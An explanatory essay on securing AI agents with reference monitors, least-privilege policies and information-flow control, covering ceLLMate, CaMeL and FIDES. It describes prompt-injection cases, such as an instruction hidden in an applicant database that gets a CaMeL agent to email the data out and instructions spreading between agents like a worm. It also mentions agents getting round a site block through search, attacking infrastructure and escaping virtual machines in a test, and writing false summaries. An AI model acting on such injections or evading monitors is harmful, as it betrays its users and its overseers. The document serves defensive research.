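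Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the firm's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine has "too much attack surface", meaning too many features that could contain a flaw. The traditional remedy is a smaller trusted computing base that engineers can examine thoroughly. The position paper acknowledges that building and validating one is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. The dispute is largely about whether a container small enough to verify would still be useful enough for a modern agent, which the paper does not show.

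Green raises a different problem in a passage that Willison quotes. OpenAI's agents each had their own sandbox, but they still changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions. Personal agents could do the same through email, Slack and shared documents, and a malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Stronger sandboxes would not prevent this, because the instructions travel through channels that the agents need for their work. Preventing it would require controlling the flow of information, which the authors list among the unsolved problems.

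They argue for explicit policies because people can study and improve them. An engineer can identify which rule allowed an action, and can check the rules and the monitor against a specification. If a new policy allows only some of the actions the old one allowed, every action the old one blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, since a model that learns to resist one attack may get worse at resisting another. But the argument assumes that the monitor works, and the virtual machine escapes cast doubt on that.

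Protections in and around the model also help. When OpenAI repeated a test like the one in the incident with ChatGPT's production instructions and controls, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. In the original test, OpenAI had therefore removed a useful layer of protection while the sandbox was weak.

Agents can do more damage as companies give them more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine.

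### Attackers, mistakes and misaligned goals

The design is meant to cover both prompt injection and failures that involve no attacker, such as the OpenAI incident. If the policy forbids sending customer records outside the company, the monitor should block the transfer whether it results from an attacker's instructions, a model error, or a goal that training unintentionally gave the model. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reasons similarly that if passwords and other credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can leak them, whatever the cause.

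The position paper does not address existential risk or how to remove deception from models. Its method can only block actions that the policy forbids, and a model can do harm with actions that the policy allows. For example, an agent allowed to summarize the user's emails could write a false summary, and the monitor would detect only a permitted change to a permitted file.

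## Writing permissions for tasks given in ordinary language

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it has, so someone must first write a policy that fits the task. This is manageable on a phone. Android's makers define a set of permissions, an app's developer picks the ones the app needs, and the user sees the list. The app has a fixed purpose, and a reviewer can read its code to check whether it needs every permission listed.

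An agent has no such developer, only a user who may know nothing about security and whose next request may be quite different. A list of permissions long enough to cover everything the agent might do would protect against very little. For now, vendors leave much of the work of limiting permissions to users. OpenAI's documentation, for example, advises them to enable only the connectors that the current task needs, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as least privilege enforced by hand.

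### The GitLab example

Christodorescu and colleagues take the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, and each problem has a numbered page called an issue. A least-privilege policy for a browser agent would have three parts:

- The agent may open issue 745.
- It may write in the comment box there.
- It may not touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's logged-in browser.

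Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. If the user then adds "summarize issue 745 for me", the agent still needs permission to read the page but no longer needs permission to write on it.

Working out the new permissions is difficult because the agent has already opened the page, and its context now contains comments that strangers may have written. If a model derives the permissions from that context, a stranger could influence the result by commenting that a proper summary requires the project's access tokens. The system could safely erase the context and start again, but the agent would then lose everything it has learned.

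Ignoring the page would also make the agent less helpful. If issue 745 depends on another issue, the agent should summarize both, but it can learn about the dependency only from the untrusted page. Christodorescu and colleagues want policies written in formal languages, so that software can work out how a new policy changes the agent's powers. A change from commenting to reading could then go through automatically, but access to a second issue would add to the agent's powers, so somebody would still have to decide whether to allow it.

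### Clicks and web requests

Even a correct policy needs a place where software can enforce it. A browser agent works by clicking, typing and scrolling. A rule allowing it to click at position (246, 1023) is useless, because the same spot may open an email on one page and delete it on another. This is an example of the semantic gap, the mismatch between the level where a rule makes sense and the level where software can enforce it.

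Fernandes's group encountered the gap while building a sandbox for browser agents. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe trying to keep an agent off the forum Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it, but the agent could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

Their solution relies on the fact that clicks which change a user's data normally make the browser send the website an HTTP request, and these requests have stable meanings. On GitLab, for example, one particular request always adds an SSH key, a credential for getting into the account. ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that checks the requests:

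1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to actions such as "view cart" and "place order". They or another trusted party also write a menu of policies, such as one that allows purchases up to a chosen amount.
2. When the user sets a task, a language model picks the smallest set of policies that will do and fills in details such as a $50 limit. It sees only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page cannot influence the choice.
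3. The user reviews the selection and confirms it.
4. The extension blocks any request that the selected policies do not allow. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

The researchers tested how well three leading models of late 2025 chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. Each model got more than 94% of the tasks right in every category. The models were less reliable on 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a price limit. They got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. Some errors only made the agent less useful, as when a model let the agent create a list but not rename one. Others gave it the wrong permissions or too many, as when a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

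A model therefore remains in the trusted computing base, although attackers cannot send it input. The safeguard against its mistakes is a confirmation prompt, and Fernandes himself doubts that such prompts work once people click "yes" out of habit.

To test the blocking, the team assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts for attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's SSH key, while the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This confirms that the enforcement works, but every script did something the policy forbade. An attacker could still make the agent post a harmful comment, because ceLLMate does not examine what a permitted comment contains or track where its contents came from. It also does not cover WebSockets, a channel many sites use for live updates. So far it handles only single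 tasks, not conversations, so the GitLab follow-up remains unsolved.

The extension slowed a 14-second series of page loads by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300. The larger burden falls on websites. The team mapped 51 GitLab functions by hand, and somebody has to update a sitemap whenever the site changes in a way that matters. Meng and colleagues say that developers already maintain similar security files and that outside groups could help, as they do with ad-blocking lists. But they also doubt that websites will soon offer agents purpose-built tools, since most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. The same doubt applies to sitemaps. Google has already introduced a coarser protection for browser agents. Meng and colleagues say it distinguishes only between permission to read a site and permission to both read and change it.

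### From a sentence to a formal rule

ceLLMate picks from a menu that people wrote in advance. An agent with more varied work would need new rules. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Fernandes and his co-authors propose software that translates user requests, developers' instructions and regulations into a formal policy, which a conventional monitor then enforces. Their standard for a correct translation is "mutual entailment": in every situation the agent could reach, the original words and the formal policy must allow exactly the same actions.

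Nobody can fully check whether a formal policy matches the sentence it is based on. Software can work out what the policy allows, but the sentence is open to interpretation. For example, "do not share sensitive data" leaves unclear whether a colleague's phone number is sensitive and whether adding it to a team calendar counts as sharing. A model could compare the sentence with the policy, but its answer would only probably be right, so the monitor might still enforce the wrong rule every time.

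Fernandes and his co-authors would make the problem easier to solve by defining vague words in advance, for example with a list of trusted sites. Limiting how people phrase requests and what the formal rules can express might also make the check more reliable. They also want any translator to come with a bound on how far its policy can differ from the original words. They present these ideas as open research.

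Google Cloud takes a different approach with the "semantic governance" engine it sells to companies, whose administrators write rules in plain English. A language model checks each tool call that an agent proposes against these rules and the user's request, without anyone translating the rules into a formal language. If the user asked for a summary of a calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the engine should block it. Fernandes did not design the engine; UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* credits the design to Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai.

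The engine can handle rules that are too vague for a formal policy, and administrators can change them without touching any code. However, it relies on a model to judge each action, which is what Fernandes and his co-authors object to. The engine also receives the chat history, so if this includes an email that the agent has read, an attacker may be able to get text directly to the model that judges the actions. Google recommends using the engine in addition to ordinary access controls, not as a replacement. One of its sample rules, a ban on automatic refunds above $75, doesn't really need a language model, since it could be enforced by comparing two numbers, as ceLLMate does with its spending limits.

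### Tool manuals, skills and code on web pages

Permissions are harder to write because the user is one of several legitimate sources of instructions. Agents also have to follow tool manuals and "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. Like prompt injections, these texts are meant to change what the agent does.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web pages that load code from other sites. A page's owner can list the sites that may supply code, confine embedded content to a sandbox, and have the browser reject code that has changed since the owner approved it. These controls work because the browser can identify the address each piece of code came from and restrict what the code does. It is hard to establish where an agent's instructions came from, and nothing reliably limits their influence once they are in the model's context. A web page also has an owner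 who decides what it loads, whereas an agent may find an unreviewed manual halfway through a task.

Digital signatures could at least show who wrote a manual. Fernandes and his co-authors think signed documentation might justify looser restrictions, but they warn that a signature proves origin, not safety. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents that behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Then someone added a line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the tool reached hundreds of organizations before it was removed. If the publisher added the line, a valid signature would not have prevented this.

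### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES are two research designs that limit how much untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. Both draw on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. One plans the actions without seeing untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, the planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program for the whole task. To send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the program would fetch the notes, have the second model summarize them and email the result. An instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary but could not add a step to the program. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy before making it. If the program contains branches, untrusted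 data may still determine which one runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's flexibility makes plans hard to analyse in advance, and proposes a simpler language.

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to groups of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email. The researchers solved this by sending data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models cannot see.

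*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable that the planner can pass on without reading, like FlowFence's opaque handles. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, such as whether any email asks for a meeting, it can have the second model answer only yes or no. That answer can't contain a hidden instruction, but an attacker can still cause an unwanted meeting by asking for one.

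The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without policies, an ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With policies, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES fell for any. The advantage of FIDES is that it usually gets more work done under the same rules, as these completion rates without an attack show:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
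|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy is meant to stop some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is hard to tell apart from a prompt injection. Other tasks were lost because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

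Newer models also lose less performance under CaMeL, but the loss is still large. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test of prompt injections, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. They caution that stronger attacks might succeed, since large-scale testing has found attacks that work on every leading model tested. Even so, a developer who sees no successful attacks and a large drop in completed tasks has an obvious reason to leave CaMeL out.

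### Labels that pile up

FIDES uses information-flow control, the technique behind FlowFence. Each piece of data has a label that can record who may read it and who may have written it. Software can track data between variables in an ordinary program, but a language model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a given sentence. The only safe assumption is that the output carries the union of the labels of all the inputs.

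Suppose Ana asks an agent to write Ben a note about a project, and the agent reads three sources:

| | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Ana, Dev | Dev |
| Email thread | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Public web page | Anyone | Anyone |
| The agent's note | Ana | Anyone |

The note inherits every restriction on its three sources. Only Ana may read all three, so the agent may not send the note to Ben, even if every sentence in it comes from emails he has already seen. Anyone could have written the web page, so the note also counts as untrusted, and the agent cannot use it to justify a payment. If Ana saves the note and the agent reads it next week, whatever the agent writes then has the same restrictions. Eventually almost everything carries almost every label and the agent can do very little, a problem known as label explosion.

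Fernandes and his co-authors suggest several remedies. Software could estimate how much information each source contributed, instead of treating every source as if it had contributed everything. It could remove or alter a source and check whether the agent's actions change, or researchers could trace the influence inside the model. These estimates may not be enough to protect secrets, because a source that barely influenced the note might still have contributed one salary. A safer method is to regenerate the note without the salary file, since the model cannot reveal salaries it was not given. Costa and colleagues describe a similar earlier method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone.

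Some exceptions will always be necessary. Declassification permits a specific release of sensitive information, such as sending this one note to Ben. Endorsement lets the system treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, such as following a signed manual. Fernandes and his co-authors insist that the policy authorize each exception and that the monitor still check the resulting actions. A person can approve exceptions, though frequent requests would bring back the habit of clicking "yes".

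Labels also miss some indirect leaks. FIDES restricts where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent emails Ben only when a salary is above a certain figure, Ben learns something about the salary just from getting an email.

### Harm spread over many actions

A policy that considers each request on its own can miss harm that builds up across requests. An agent allowed to check out a shopping cart under $50 could check out two carts at $49 each. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting requests, so that a policy allows only one purchase.

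Fernandes's group had worked on rules of this kind in 2024, for apps that connect to cloud services. Cao and colleagues found two reasons these apps get too much access. The service defines the available permissions, so Travis CI, a tool for testing code, had to accept permission to change private code that it only needed to read. The service also checks each request independently of earlier ones, so Google Calendar cannot limit Zoom to the events that Zoom created.

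In their design, the app keeps a log of its past actions and sends the relevant part with each request. The server stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, so a thief with the app's token cannot alter the log or send an old copy. One of their rules lets a travel planner read each email only once, which would stop the thief from reading messages the planner had already read. The checks slowed requests involving a single item by 4.3%.

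Lotfi and colleagues argue that agents need much more than this. In one example, an agent that manages a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its check, but together they make the network miss a required recovery time. In another, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each of them justified, and breaks a rule about total observation time. Neither case involves an attacker. Lotfi and colleagues observe that most existing guards check each action separately, and that the few that enforce rules over time rely on handwritten rules.

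This is a fair criticism of many current systems, but not of outside enforcement in general. Cao and colleagues had already built checks that depend on past actions, and Costa and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend FIDES to do the same. Writing the rule is harder. Counting purchases is easy, but to protect the recovery time, the monitor would need information about how each change affects the whole network. If several agents share the work, it would also need a record of what all of them have done.
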